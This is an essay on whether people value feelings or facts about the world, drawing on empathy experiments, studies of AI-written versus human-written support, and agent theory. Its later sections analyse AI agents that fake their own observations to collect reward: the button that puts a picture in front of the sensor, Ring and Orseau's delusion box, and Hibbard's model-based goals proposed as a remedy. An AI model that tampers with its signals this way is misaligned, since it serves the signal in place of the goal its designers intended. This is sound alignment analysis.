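Love is the hardest case for the felt-state view, because a loving person seems to want someone else to be well, and the other person's well-being isn't one of her own feelings. If her real aim is her own feelings, she should stop helping whenever she can get them more easily another way. Nobody can offer real people Maya's choice between a friend's recovery and a forged letter, but psychologists have come fairly close.

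### Watching Elaine

The social psychologist Daniel Batson tested this for much of his career. In *Evidence for Altruism*, Batson and Shaw (1991) defend the *empathy-altruism hypothesis* that feeling empathy for someone in need produces a motive whose ultimate goal is to benefit that person. By empathy Batson means warm, sympathetic concern, as opposed to being upset oneself.

An alternative explanation is that people help to relieve the distress they feel when they see someone suffer. Both accounts explain why someone would help a person in front of them. But In-Mind's *Altruism* explains that they make different predictions about an onlooker who can easily leave, because leaving ends her exposure to the suffering without helping the sufferer.

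Batson and four colleagues published a test of this in 1981. They had 44 female students each watch what seemed to be a live broadcast of another student, Elaine, receiving electric shocks during a memory task. Elaine was really an actress on videotape. She acted as though she was in obvious pain and said that a childhood accident with an electric fence had made her react badly to shocks. The experimenter then asked each student whether she would take Elaine's place.

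The researchers had told half the women that they would watch only two of Elaine's ten trials, and the other half that they would watch all ten. To vary empathy, they had also shown each woman a questionnaire in which Elaine's values and interests either matched her own or clashed with them. This is how many offered to take the shocks:

| | Could leave after two trials | Had to watch all ten |
|---|---|---|
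| Elaine unlike the observer (less empathy) | 18% | 64% |
| Elaine like the observer (more empathy) | 91% | 82% |

Women who had little in common with Elaine mostly helped only if they would otherwise have to keep watching her, as you would expect if they wanted to stop feeling upset. Women who resembled her helped whether or not they could leave. Each helping rate comes from just 11 women, though, so one woman deciding differently would change it by nine percentage points.

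Similarity might also have affected the women in some way other than through empathy. In a second experiment, the researchers gave students a placebo and told some that it would make them feel warm and sensitive and others that it would make them uneasy. Students who blamed the pill for their warmth would think they felt mainly distress about Elaine, and those who blamed it for their unease would think they felt mainly empathy. In the distress group, 33 percent helped when leaving was easy and 75 percent when it was hard. In the empathy group, 83 percent helped when leaving was easy and 58 percent when it was hard. Batson hadn't predicted the drop in the empathy group, but it amounts to three people in groups of 12. In-Mind counts more than half a dozen experiments of this kind. When empathy was low, people consistently helped less if they could easily leave.

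Someone who feels for Elaine may expect to keep picturing her after leaving the room. Two later experiments therefore varied how easily people expected to stop thinking about the victim. Those who felt empathy still helped more, even when they thought forgetting would be easy. Other researchers made sure that nobody could think badly of a participant who refused, and empathy was still associated with helping.

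### Helping to cheer yourself up

The psychologist Robert Cialdini proposed a different selfish motive. He argued that empathy makes people sad, and that adults have learned that good deeds lift their mood. Leaving the room wouldn't lift their mood, so Batson's test couldn't rule out this motive.

In one of two experiments published in 1987, Cialdini and colleagues encouraged students to imagine a victim's feelings, then cheered some of them up with unexpected praise or money. Among those students, empathy no longer increased helping. In the other experiment, students took a placebo they believed would hold their mood constant for a while. They still felt empathy but helped less, presumably because they didn't expect helping to make them feel better.

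If people help others to cheer themselves up, they should also help less when they expect something else to cheer them up. Mark Schaller and Cialdini (1988) reported this effect in students who expected to hear a comedy tape. But when Batson and colleagues (1989) promised participants an enjoyable video, those who felt empathy helped as much as they did without the promise. John Dovidio and colleagues (1990) presented participants with a student who had two separate problems. Participants who felt empathy about one problem were more willing to help with that problem but not with the other, even though helping with either could have improved their mood.

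Cialdini later changed his explanation. In *Reinterpreting the Empathy-Altruism Relationship When One Into One Equals Oneness* (1997), he, Brown and colleagues argued that people who feel empathy for someone come to see that person as partly themselves. In their three studies, empathy no longer predicted willingness to help once they accounted for this sense of oneness. Batson and colleagues replied the same year with experiments in which merging with the other person did not explain the effect of empathy.

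Even if Cialdini is right about oneness, that does little to support the felt-state view. Suppose Maya regards Tom as part of herself, so that in a sense she nurses him for her own sake. Her aim is still his recovery, which is not one of her feelings. A motive can be selfish without being about a feeling, as when someone selfishly wants to own a house.

A third selfish account would support the felt-state view more strongly. Kyle Smith and colleagues suggested in 1989 that helpers want to share the victim's joy at being relieved. If so, they have no reason to help someone they will never hear about again. Batson and colleagues (1991) told only some participants that they would later learn how the person was doing. People who felt little empathy helped more when they expected news, but those who felt a lot helped at least as much when they expected none. In a 1988 study by Batson's group,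 people who felt empathy were about as pleased when the victim escaped the shocks by chance as when they spared her themselves.

By 1997, Cialdini and colleagues acknowledged that Batson's hypothesis had repeatedly survived tests against selfish explanations. The dispute has not quite ended, partly because the early experiments were small and each tested only one selfish motive, so a mixture of motives could still explain the results. William McAuliffe and colleagues (2018) ran a much larger study online. Concern for a distressed person predicted how supportive people's messages to her were, while their own distress and their sense of oneness with her did not. This is only a correlation, but it is the one Batson's hypothesis predicts.

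A defender of the felt-state view can say that a belief about Elaine also affects the helper's feelings, whether or not the helper hears any news later. That is probably true of most helpers, but the feelings could still cause helping without being its aim. If they were the aim, people should let the victim suffer once something else has made them feel better. Cialdini's students seemed to behave that way when he gave them praise or money. Most of the later evidence points the other way, so I lean toward Batson's side, though I don't consider the question closed.

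### The same words from a person and from a machine

Anna wants to be cared for. With language models, researchers can run a new kind of experiment on that wish, in which they keep a comforting message the same and change only whether the reader believes a person wrote it.

Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, asked people to describe a complex situation they were dealing with. Each person then received a reply from a human or an AI, sometimes with a false label of which it was. The AI's replies did better on every measure, including how heard and understood people felt. But people felt less heard when a reply was labeled as coming from an AI. According to Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, these two effects cancelled out when the labels were true, so people felt equally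 heard by humans and AI.

*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people respond differently to a reply when they believe a person wrote it. Across nine studies with 6,282 participants, AI wrote every reply, but the researchers told some participants that it came from another person. Those participants found the reply more empathic and supportive, and they felt more positive and fewer negative emotions after reading it. These effects were weaker among those who suspected that the person had used AI.

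The effect is modest. In the first of the nine studies, the two groups' ratings of empathy differed by about a third of a standard deviation. Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated that study as a class project with 272 participants and a newer model, and found a difference of nearly half a standard deviation. Both groups still rated the replies highly, with averages of 8.5 out of 10 for the AI label and 9.2 for the human label in the printed statistical test, though the write-up gives slightly different figures.

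The label matters more for some kinds of empathy than for others. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?* describes a study in which Rubin's team had the AI write replies that emphasized either understanding the person, sharing their feelings or caring about them. The label made almost no difference when the reply emphasized understanding, but it mattered when the reply expressed shared feeling or care. People seem willing to accept that a machine has understood them, but "I'm so sorry, my heart aches for you" means less to them if they think the writer feels nothing.

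Some of the penalty may come from a general distrust of AI and have nothing to do with care. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* reports that an AI label made medical advice seem less reliable and less empathic by about the same amount. General distrust would explain that result, but not why Rubin's participants gave a machine nearly full credit for understanding them.

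The people who received a falsely labelled reply were in Anna's position. They felt more supported because they wrongly believed that someone had written to them. Both views can accept this. On the felt-state view, a belief about the source helps produce the feeling people want. On the world-directed view, people want someone to care, and the feeling depends on whether they think someone does. The experiments do rule out a simpler version of Sotala's chain in which the words alone produce the feeling, since everyone received the same words.

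### Choosing a person anyway

People's choices between a human and an AI are better evidence of what they want than their ratings of replies they have already received. Rubin's team offered participants an immediate reply from an AI or a later one from a human. Many chose to wait, saying they expected a person to understand them better, share their feelings, care more and make them less lonely. The magazine Nautilus reports that 40 percent were willing to wait up to two years.

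In another study, the human would only read about the participant's experience, without replying. *The Value of Perceiving a Human Response*, an earlier account of this research, reports that people were willing to wait just as long to be read as to get a reply, and that some would wait up to two years for either.

The felt-state view has trouble explaining this, because someone who is read but not answered receives no comforting words. She gives up an immediate message that would probably make her feel better so that somebody will eventually know what happened to her. A defender of the view could reply that she looks forward to the feeling of having been read. Perhaps she does, but Butler's point about appetite applies here too, because she would hardly enjoy that feeling unless she already cared whether anyone knew. The result is also limited because people only said they would wait two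 years, without having to do it.

In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) repeatedly had people choose between empathy from a human and empathy from an AI, and always told them the truth about the source. In the first three studies, participants imagined a series of situations, such as arriving to visit their father and learning that he had died in his sleep. For each one, they picked a card from a deck marked "HUMAN" or "AI" and read a reply from that source. In the fourth study, they described events from their own lives and received replies written for them.

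| Study | Who wrote the human replies | Chose the human | AI's lead in ratings, on a seven-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (152 people) | Student assistants | 57% | 0.89 for overall quality |
| 2 (196 students) | Student assistants | 58% | 0.84 for feeling heard |
| 3 (195 students) | Selected writers, some of them crisis responders | 62% | 0.21 for feeling heard |
| 4 (148 people, own experiences) | Strangers recruited online | 58% | 0.26 for feeling heard |

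People chose the human more often than the AI, even though the AI made them feel more heard. Nearly everyone in the first three studies tried the AI at least once, including all 196 students in the second, so they had a chance to notice the difference. Someone who wanted only to feel heard should have come to choose the AI deck more often.

But the preference was slight, and about a quarter of the participants in the first and fourth studies chose the AI most of the time. People also rated only the replies they had chosen, so they may have picked the AI when it suited the occasion. Wenger and colleagues suggest that a general aversion to algorithms could explain the choices. A defender of the felt-state view could also say that people wanted a feeling that the AI didn't supply as well. The AI's replies were not clearly better than good human replies in how connected people felt to the responder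 or how authentic the reply seemed.

Participants thought the AI had put more effort into its replies than the humans had, which makes it hard to believe that they were thinking carefully about who cared for them. Some may have answered as though the AI were a person, or judged effort by the length and polish of the text.

*AI-Generated Empathy*, a review of this research, likewise finds that people rate AI-written text as more empathic, rate it lower when they know an AI wrote it, and still tend to prefer a human. These findings fit the world-directed view better than the felt-state view, but only for some people and by a small margin.

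### Less lonely with nobody there

Users of companion apps have gone further than the participants in these experiments by talking for weeks or months with a program designed to act like a friend or partner. Most users know that it is a program.

Julian De Freitas and colleagues (2025) found that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching online videos did. Feeling heard explained much of the benefit. Ovsyannikova and colleagues describe an older experiment in which people talked about their feelings for 25 minutes and benefited equally whether they believed their partner was a human or a program. Putting a painful experience into words may help no matter who is listening.

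So much of the feeling can arise without any belief that a person is there. This supports the early links of Sotala's chain, in which responsive words can produce warmth on their own, as a smile can. Someone who opens an app just to feel less lonely has got what she wanted, like someone who asks a friend for an exaggerated compliment.

It is less clear whether feeling cared for by an app satisfies people in the longer run. On the felt-state view, someone who gets enough of the feeling from an app should lose interest in human company, except for its other benefits. Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues (2025) followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it more each day spent less time with other people, as the felt-state view would predict, but they were also lonelier, which suggests that they weren't getting the feeling from ChatGPT. The researchers had assigned people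 to different kinds of conversation but not to different amounts of use, so lonely people may have chosen to use it more.

Surveys have the same limitation. Zhao describes earlier work on Character.AI, an app for talking with invented characters. It found that users of companions on the app valued the emotional support and felt less lonely, but that using the companions was associated with lower well-being. The support may have been a poor substitute for friends, or people with few friends may have been unhappier to begin with.

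Most people think that AI can't truly feel or care, according to Raveendhran and Foulk (2026), who note that studies disagree about whether its support is fulfilling. But a user can know that her companion is a program and still half believe that it is fond of her. Her case wouldn't show what happens when someone feels cared for without believing it. Researchers would need to ask users what they believe about their companions, and then see whether those who firmly believe that the companion doesn't care about them go on looking for someone who does.

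### The blanket in the copying machine

A companion app offers a substitute for a friend, but the substitute differs from a friend in many obvious ways. Bruce Hood and Paul Bloom (2008) studied substitutes that seemed identical to the originals. They showed children aged three to six two boxes with lights and dials, and used a conjuring trick to make it seem that this machine could copy anything placed inside it. Some of the children had brought a blanket or soft toy that they slept with every night, and others had brought a toy that they liked but weren't attached to.

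The researchers offered to copy each child's object in a machine and asked whether the child wanted to take home the original or the copy. Children who had brought an ordinary toy were often happy to take the copy. Those who had brought a cherished object mostly wanted the original, and a few wouldn't let the researchers put it in the machine.

Suppose a girl called Lily wants her own blanket and not a copy that looks, feels and smells the same. A detector that responds only to those qualities would respond equally to both blankets, so her preference must depend on something else. That is probably the blanket's history, because she has slept with this one since she was a baby.

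Lily can use new cues to identify her blanket, just as the kangaroo rat can learn new signs of a snake. If someone shuffled the boxes while she was out of the room, she could find out which blanket was hers from her mother, a video or a mark on the label. A longer sensory pattern, such as *the blanket I saw go into the left-hand box*, therefore wouldn't fully capture the blanket's history.

Since the machine was a trick, no child could compare a worn blanket with its copy, and some may have worried that the copy wouldn't smell right. Hood and Bloom's second study avoids this problem because it used real pairs of identical objects. The researchers told some six-year-olds that an object had belonged to Queen Elizabeth II and others that it was special because it was made of silver. Children often valued the Queen's object more than its copy, but they showed no such preference for the silver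 one. They seem to have cared about the original when its history mattered, rather than simply distrusting copies.

The felt-state reply is again that Lily wants comfort, and a blanket she believes is a copy would comfort her less. Hood and Bloom's results don't rule this out. If her parents secretly replaced the blanket, she would presumably sleep just as well, because her comfort depends on believing she has the original.

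The reply does change the felt-state view, however. The feeling can no longer depend only on sensory patterns, because Lily must be able to think about which of two identical things has a particular past. Once she can think about that, she can also want the one with that past. More experiments on what people feel after learning the truth cannot show whether she wants that one or only the comfort of believing she has it, because she would be upset on either view.

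To test whether people value the fact or the feeling, an experiment could make them choose between what is true and what they will later believe. An adult with a dead parent's wedding ring could choose between keeping the ring but later believing it was a copy, and keeping a copy but later believing it was the ring. People who had written about a painful experience could choose between having a person read it but believing a machine had, and having a machine read it but believing a person had. Batson's participants could choose between sparing Elaine but later believing she had suffered, and leaving her to suffer but later believing she was fine. In each case, people who chose the first option would be giving up the better feeling to get the real thing.

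Such choices would mostly have to be hypothetical, and the thought of being fooled might put people off, as it may do with the experience machine. In a smaller test with real messages, researchers could give people a comforting letter, let them enjoy it for a day, and then offer a sealed envelope that reveals whether a person wrote it. Someone who wanted only the comfort would have a good reason to leave the envelope closed, especially if she already believed that the writer was human. Many people would open it out of curiosity, so a second group would need an envelope that reveals something trivial, such as the day the letter was written. If people were much keener to learn whether someone had cared enough to write than to learn the day, even when the answer could only disappoint them, comfort alone would not explain the difference.

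## Goals defined over observations and goals defined over a world-model

The experiments so far changed one fact and left the rest of a person's picture of the world alone. Lily has to work out which blanket is hers, but not whether blankets exist. A new theory can be more disruptive, because it may not include the thing someone wanted. Researchers have studied this problem for artificial agents, in models simple enough to calculate. In these models, a lot depends on whether the agent's goal is about its observations or about the world.

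In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, Peter de Blanc (2011) imagines an agent that knows only classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. In classical physics, temperature depends on how atoms move. If the agent then adopts a quantum theory in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, its goal may no longer refer to anything, and it can't plan until it has translated the goal into the new terms. An agent avoids this problem if its goal is about its *percepts*, the signals it gets from its sensors, because the possible signals stay the same whatever theory explains them. De Blanc disliked this solution because people build agents to change the world, and an agent that cares only about a signal may tamper with the signal instead.

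Feelings differ from sensor readings, but a goal about either doesn't refer to anything outside the agent. This is roughly why Sotala expected core values to survive most changes of theory.

### The corridor

In De Blanc's worked example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four locations. It can step left or right, and trying to step past an end leaves it where it is. Its sensor shows whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five locations.

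Most people would say the agent should still go to the right end. De Blanc allows that, at a stretch, someone might choose the location one step short of it, because the corridor is longer than the agent expected. He wanted a procedure that would find the answer using only the structure of the two models, not the locations' names.

Each model states where a step leads from every location and what the sensor reads there:

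| Location | Old model: a step right leads to | Old model: sensor reads | New model: a step right leads to | New model: sensor reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | left end | 2 | left end |
| 2 | 3 | neither end | 3 | neither end |
| 3 | 4 | neither end | 4 | neither end |
| 4 | 4 | right end | 5 | neither end |
| 5 | (no such location) | (no such location) | 5 | right end |

Steps to the left work the same way in reverse. In the formula below, $T_0^x$ is the old model's rule about where action *x* leads, and $A_0$ is its rule about sensor readings. $T_1^x$ and $A_1$ are the corresponding rules in the new model.

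De Blanc looked for a map φ from new locations to old ones and a map ψ from old to new. Either map may send a location to several others with different probabilities. A good pair of maps lets each model simulate the other. To predict a step in the new corridor, the agent should be able to translate its location into the old model, take the step there, and translate the result back. The old model should also predict the right sensor readings for the new locations, and the same must hold in the other direction.

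De Blanc measured each mismatch with the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, written D below. Here every true outcome is certain, so the divergence is minus the logarithm of the probability that the simulation gave to the true outcome. A perfect prediction costs nothing, and ruling out something that happens costs infinitely much. The best maps minimize the total:

$$\sum_{x}D(T_1^x\,\|\,\psi T_0^x\varphi)+D(A_1\,\|\,A_0\varphi)+\sum_{x}D(T_0^x\,\|\,\varphi T_1^x\psi)+D(A_0\,\|\,A_1\psi)$$

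The sums run over the two actions. (The sensor terms in the printed formula don't multiply out, so the ones here follow de Blanc's description in words.) A computer searched for good maps from random starting points and found several that no small change would improve. The best of ten runs gave these two maps:

| Location | From new to old (φ) | From old to new (ψ) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | old 1 | new 1 |
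| 2 | old 2 | new 2 (71.5%), new 3 (27%) or new 1 (1.4%) |
| 3 | old 2 (50.3%) or old 3 (49.6%) | new 4 (71.5%), new 3 (28.3%) or new 1 (0.1%) |
| 4 | old 3 | new 5 |
| 5 | old 4 | (no such location) |

Because of the sensor, φ maps the ends of the new model to the ends of the old one. Only the old location 4 produces the right-end reading, so mapping the new location 5 anywhere else would predict the wrong reading. The new middle location has no counterpart in the old model, and φ splits it about evenly between the old locations 2 and 3.

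The simulation is only approximate in the middle. Suppose the agent is at the new location 3 and steps right, which actually takes it to location 4. In the old model, it starts at 2 or 3 with equal probability, and the step takes it to 3 or 4. Translating back, ψ gives a 50 percent chance that it is at the far end and only a 36 percent chance that it is at location 4. The simulation is exact for a step right from location 4 or 5.

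To translate the goal, the agent gives each new location the average value of the old locations it might correspond to. The old values were 0, 0, 0 and 1. The new ones are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, so the agent still walks to the right end.

The method would have worked less well for a goal that the sensor doesn't mark. If the agent had wanted to stand at the old location 2, the same map would give the new locations values of 0, 1, 0.5, 0 and 0. The agent could then half satisfy its goal by standing in the middle, and the original goal doesn't determine whether that is right. De Blanc called his method ad hoc and said it would take too much computation for large models.

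### A goal about the reading

If the agent's goal is instead to receive the right-end reading, the agent doesn't need φ. Only location 4 produces that reading in the old model, and only location 5 does in the new one. The goal stays the same, and this agent also walks to the right end.

Suppose there is also a button that the agent has always thought did nothing. It then learns that pressing the button lowers a picture of the right-hand wall in front of its sensor, and that the picture stays there. Starting from the left end, it has ten steps:

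| What the agent does | Right-end readings | Steps at the right end |
|---|---|---|
| Walks right | 7 | 7 |
| Presses the button and stays put | 10 | 0 |

An agent that wants the reading presses the button. It knows about the picture, but the picture makes no difference to its goal, so it is not acting on a misunderstanding.

An agent that wants to be at the right end should ignore the button, but de Blanc's method doesn't ensure that it will. Learning about the picture is another change of ontology, from five states to ten, because the picture can be up or down at each location. In the five-state model, only the right end produced the right-end reading. If the new map treated standing at location 1 behind the picture as certainly *not* the right end, the old model would rule out the reading the agent actually gets there, and the method gives that mismatch an infinite penalty. The map therefore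 has to count the faked state as partly the right end, so the translated goal gives the agent some credit for faking the reading.

An agent that had always allowed for occasional sensor errors would avoid this problem, because its old model would not have treated the reading as proof. So a goal about the world is safe from fakes only if the agent's model distinguishes the condition from its signs, as Anna's model distinguishes Ben's love from his smile.

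### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) replaced the button with a more general *delusion box*, which is any mechanism that lets an agent alter its observations before it receives them. Whenever the agent acts on its surroundings, it can also choose a program for the box to run on the resulting observations.

One of their agents maximizes a reward signal between 0 and 1 that arrives with its observations. It can set the box to show a reward of 1 forever. Let *P* be the probability it assigns to having such a box, and let $\bar r$ be the average reward it expects if it has a box but doesn't use it. Trying the box is worth at least *P*. Doing without it is worth at most $P\bar r+(1-P)$, on the generous assumption that an agent with no box would get full reward. It will therefore use the box at the latest when

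$$P>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

An agent that expects half the maximum reward does so by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists. An agent that expects 90 percent of the maximum must be about 91 percent sure, so doing well by honest means delays the switch but does not prevent it.

Ring and Orseau argue that two other agents would also use the box. One wants to see a particular sequence of observations, and can use the box to produce it. The other wants to predict its observations correctly, and can use the box to make them predictable. Both blind themselves to their surroundings, while the reward-seeker needs to fake only the reward and can still see everything else. An agent that wants knowledge would not keep using the box, because it learns most from observations it did not expect, and output it has programmed itself tells it little about the world. Ring and Orseau say that these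 are arguments, not full proofs.

A reward-seeker with a delusion box may still pay attention to the world. In a simple case where the environment can overwrite the agent's own program, Ring and Orseau conclude that a reward-seeker's best strategy is the same as that of an agent whose only aim is to survive. Someone who had taken Anna's pill would have a similar reason to look before crossing the road. So a person's careful attention to the world isn't enough to show that her core values are about the world.

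### Goals over a learned model

Bill Hibbard noticed that his own motives don't seem to work like the reward-seeker's. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), he writes that he can't see or hear his dogs but believes they are resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy. He wants them to be happy, and he uses his model of the world to judge whether they are. Watching a film on television can change what he sees and hears without changing what he believes about the dogs.

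Hibbard proposed that artificial agents work the same way. The agent first uses its observations to learn a model of the world, and then calculates how well things are going from the state of the model. In one of his examples, the agent can observe a switch that is on or off and resets at random every fourth step. The agent scores a point whenever it correctly calls the next setting. If it watches the switch, it is right on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the other, which gives an average of

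$$\frac{1+1+1+0.5}{4}=0.875$$

If the agent fakes its observations, it loses track of the switch and averages 0.5. It can foresee this, so it doesn't use the delusion box. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) draws a similar distinction more formally. An agent has no incentive to delude itself if its goal depends only on the actual state of the world, but it will favor self-delusion if its goal is about reward.

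Hibbard gave examples but did not prove that every agent of this kind would refuse. His agent values observation only because it needs to keep its estimates accurate. In a world without chance, it could stop observing once it had learned how everything worked. It can also act badly if its model is wrong. As Hibbard (2013) notes in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself in the head while trying to dry his hair.

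His proposal also brings back de Blanc's problem. A designer doesn't know in advance what model the agent will learn, so she has to write the goal as a description, such as "John Smith is healthy," which may not match anything in the model. Hibbard thought people do something similar when they attach their motives to parts of what they have learned about the world, such as their mothers. People keep learning, so the part of the model that a motive is attached to can change.

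### Caring about ghosts

John Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, argues that most human values are of Hibbard's kind. He cares whether other people are happy, which he can only infer, since someone who smiles may be miserable. People may also hope that a friend who went missing ten years ago has had a good life, even if they will never find out. In Wentworth's terms, human values are functions of the latent variables in a person's model of the world, and people care about the true values of these variables, not just their own estimates. This creates a problem because the variables belong to the model and may not correspond to anything in the world.

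Wentworth's example is a person who values the happiness of ghosts. She wants the ghosts to be happy, not just to believe they are, but ghosts don't exist. Wentworth was mainly concerned with an AI that tries to help her. If the AI adopts her model of the world, it will make bad predictions, and if it uses a better one, her goal may have no meaning in that model. She faces the same choice once she stops believing in ghosts.

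This may not seem like much of a problem, since if there are no ghosts, none of them are unhappy. Abram Demski (2021), in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, therefore made the case harder. In this version, she and nearly everyone she knows try to please the ghosts of their ancestors, and this is how they justify being honest, working hard and not murdering their relatives. Then she learns that the ghosts don't exist.

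She could drop the explanation and keep the values, and still tell the truth and refrain from murder. She could instead drop everything she had justified by appeal to ghosts, leaving her with things like physical pleasure, beauty and dancing. Or she could go through her values one at a time and ask which she would have held anyway and which the belief had distorted. She could also do something close to what de Blanc's agent did and look for the nearest equivalent in her new picture of the world, such as living in a way her ancestors would have approved of.

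Demski adds that the character might not trust her own first reaction. This should puzzle a felt-state theorist. If the character had only ever wanted the comfort of thinking her ancestors were pleased, she would know what she had lost and could look for comfort elsewhere. Her uncertainty makes more sense if she wanted something about the ancestors and doesn't know what now counts as getting it. Demski invented her, so her confusion is not evidence about real people.

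A review posted under Wentworth's essay suggests preventing the crisis instead of repairing the damage. The agent would consider only theories that come with an interpretation in its original terms. In the corridor example, every theory would have to specify which of its states count as the right end. The original terms must then be loose enough to fit many possible worlds. "The right end" is probably loose enough, but "the ghosts of my ancestors" is harder to fit. A person who insisted on interpreting every theory in terms of ghosts would either never stop believing in them or end up using the word for something else.

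Most losses are less complete than this one. Demski also discusses depression, which people speak of as a single hidden condition, though many psychologists think it is a group of symptoms that reinforce one another. A man who wants his sister to get over her depression doesn't have to abandon that goal if the psychologists are right. He may even trust a psychiatrist's judgment of how depressed she is over his own. He can therefore want her free of depression on the best understanding available, without tying his goal to his present idea of it. The physics reader who worried that love cannot exist might find that love, too, is a group of things that reinforce one another.

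### Which concepts will carry over?

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves a result about which of our concepts a better theory must keep. The result concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two things they can observe, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but may explain them with different latent variables. Alice and Bob could also be the same person before and after a change of theory.

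Take a gas in a sealed container, and let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be the detailed states of two well-separated portions of it. Its temperature, $\Lambda$, meets two conditions, at least approximately. *Mediation* means that the latent variable explains everything the two observables have in common, so that once Alice knows it, learning about one portion tells her nothing more about the other:

$$P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda)$$

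*Redundancy* means that either portion is enough to reveal it:

$$\Lambda=f_1(X_1)=f_2(X_2)$$

Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that meets both conditions a *natural latent*. They prove that if Alice's variable is a natural latent, she can calculate it from any variable Bob uses that satisfies mediation, because Bob's variable has to capture everything the two portions share, including the temperature. Conversely, Alice can be sure of a translation only if each portion alone reveals her variable, because Bob could use a complete description of either portion as his.

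The result still holds approximately when its conditions are only approximately met. In one example, a woman flips a biased coin 1,000 times, and then another 1,000 times. Either batch will almost always show which side the coin favors. Someone who knows only the coin's exact bias can infer which side came up more often in the first batch with an average remaining uncertainty of at most about 0.12 bits, compared with a full bit for someone who knows nothing.

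De Blanc's classical agent can therefore probably keep its goal. If its quantum theory makes the same predictions about the portions of gas and fully explains what they have in common, the theory must represent temperature somewhere, whether or not it mentions atoms.

The theorem does not guarantee that a natural latent exists, and many pairs of observables have none. Where one does exist, Alice and Bob still have to find the translation. The theorem also requires their two models to agree about the observables, which they may not after a change of theory. A believer in ghosts might expect family quarrels to come before bad harvests, because both are signs that the ancestors are angry. If her new theory treats quarrels and harvests as unrelated, the theorem gives her no reason to expect that theory to contain anything corresponding to the ancestors' anger.

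What carries over to a better theory may also not be what the person wanted. Let $X_1$ be how Ben behaves toward Anna during the week and $X_2$ how he behaves toward her at weekends. Either would show that he treats her warmly. If his warm treatment of her explained everything $X_1$ and $X_2$ had in common, it would be a natural latent, and any later theory that explained his behavior would have to include it. His love would not be a natural latent, because he is such a good actor that he would behave the same way whether or not he loved her. A better theory of Ben may still include love, especially if it also has to explain his diary, but his behavior toward Anna doesn't guarantee that.

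### Impact without a change in the world

The corridor also illustrates Turner's claim that how big a deal an event is does not depend primarily on how much it changes the state of the world. Repainting every wall would make the whole corridor look different without affecting an agent that wants to stand at the right end. That agent could no longer get what it wants if someone bolted a door just before the last location, even though almost everything else would stay the same. An agent that wants only the right-end reading would hardly mind the bolted door as long as the button worked, but a broken button would be a disaster for it.

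The physics reader was part of Turner's case. Only her beliefs have changed, yet it may seem to her that everything has changed. This would be odd if impact were a matter of world states, but it makes sense if impact depends on her ability to get what she wants, because she can no longer tell what would count as getting it.

Turner's argument that world states are the wrong thing to measure concerns how people judge the importance of events. It does not settle what people want, so it does not support the felt-state view. Someone who wants her husband to love her wants a particular fact about the world to be true, even if she is indifferent to most other facts and to most changes in the positions of particles.

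### How far does the immunity go?

Sotala was right that a goal about a fixed signal stays well defined however a person's theory of the world changes. If Anna wanted only to trigger an inborn smile detector wired to her eyes, nothing she read in a textbook could make her unsure of what she wanted. She would also not object to a device that triggered the detector, even if no one was smiling.

But the adults in Sotala's account no longer rely on the infant's detector. The learned model that grew out of it needs categories like *partner* and *pretending*, which are part of the person's picture of the world and can change with it. De Blanc's agent could depend on its percepts because the corridor's length had no effect on what its sensor could output. Anna's feeling also depends on her picture of the world, so after she reads the diary, the same smile no longer makes her feel loved.

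Wanting to feel loved would still be a well-defined goal, so the immunity remains to that extent, but it may not help much. Someone who becomes convinced that nobody really loves anybody could know exactly which feeling she missed and have no way to get it back. If Barrett is right that people construct emotions out of learned concepts, even the goal may not stay well defined, because a person who gave up the concept of being loved might no longer have that feeling.

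Sotala could reply that the detector is mostly isolated from a person's theories. But the more isolated it is, the easier it is to fool, and a detector that responds to a diary or a friend's warning must take in some new beliefs. He can reasonably say that it responds to news about particular people but not to physics. That would protect the physics reader, but not someone whose new beliefs are about love itself.

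The world-directed view can explain the physics reader's recovery just as well. Particle physics doesn't predict that her husband will behave any differently. He will still remember what she told him yesterday and look worried if she is ill. A theory that explained this behavior would need something that plays the role of *my husband cares about me*, even if it is made of particles. Once she saw that the textbook had described what love is made of, and hadn't shown that love doesn't exist, she could go on wanting his love and not just the feeling of being loved.

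So a value that survives a new theory could be about a feeling, or about something the new theory still includes. We could distinguish these by looking at cases where the new theory leaves out what the person valued while the familiar cues continue, as when someone stops believing in God but still goes to church and sings the same hymns.

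## What happens to people's values when their picture of reality changes

Losing faith in God is the usual human example of an ontological crisis. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, argued on LessWrong in 2012 that it is a mild one at most, because the ex-believer's world still contains herself, other people and ordinary matter, and differs from the old one mainly in having no God. He thought that physics requires a bigger change in everyone's picture of reality, and that people get by without really facing it.

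### Keeping the old picture for valuing

Wei Dai imagined a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. Its goal is defined in terms of everyday objects such as coins. A prankster then replaces the robot's model of the world with one based on modern particle physics. The program crashes because the new model doesn't provide the list of everyday objects it needs to evaluate the goal.

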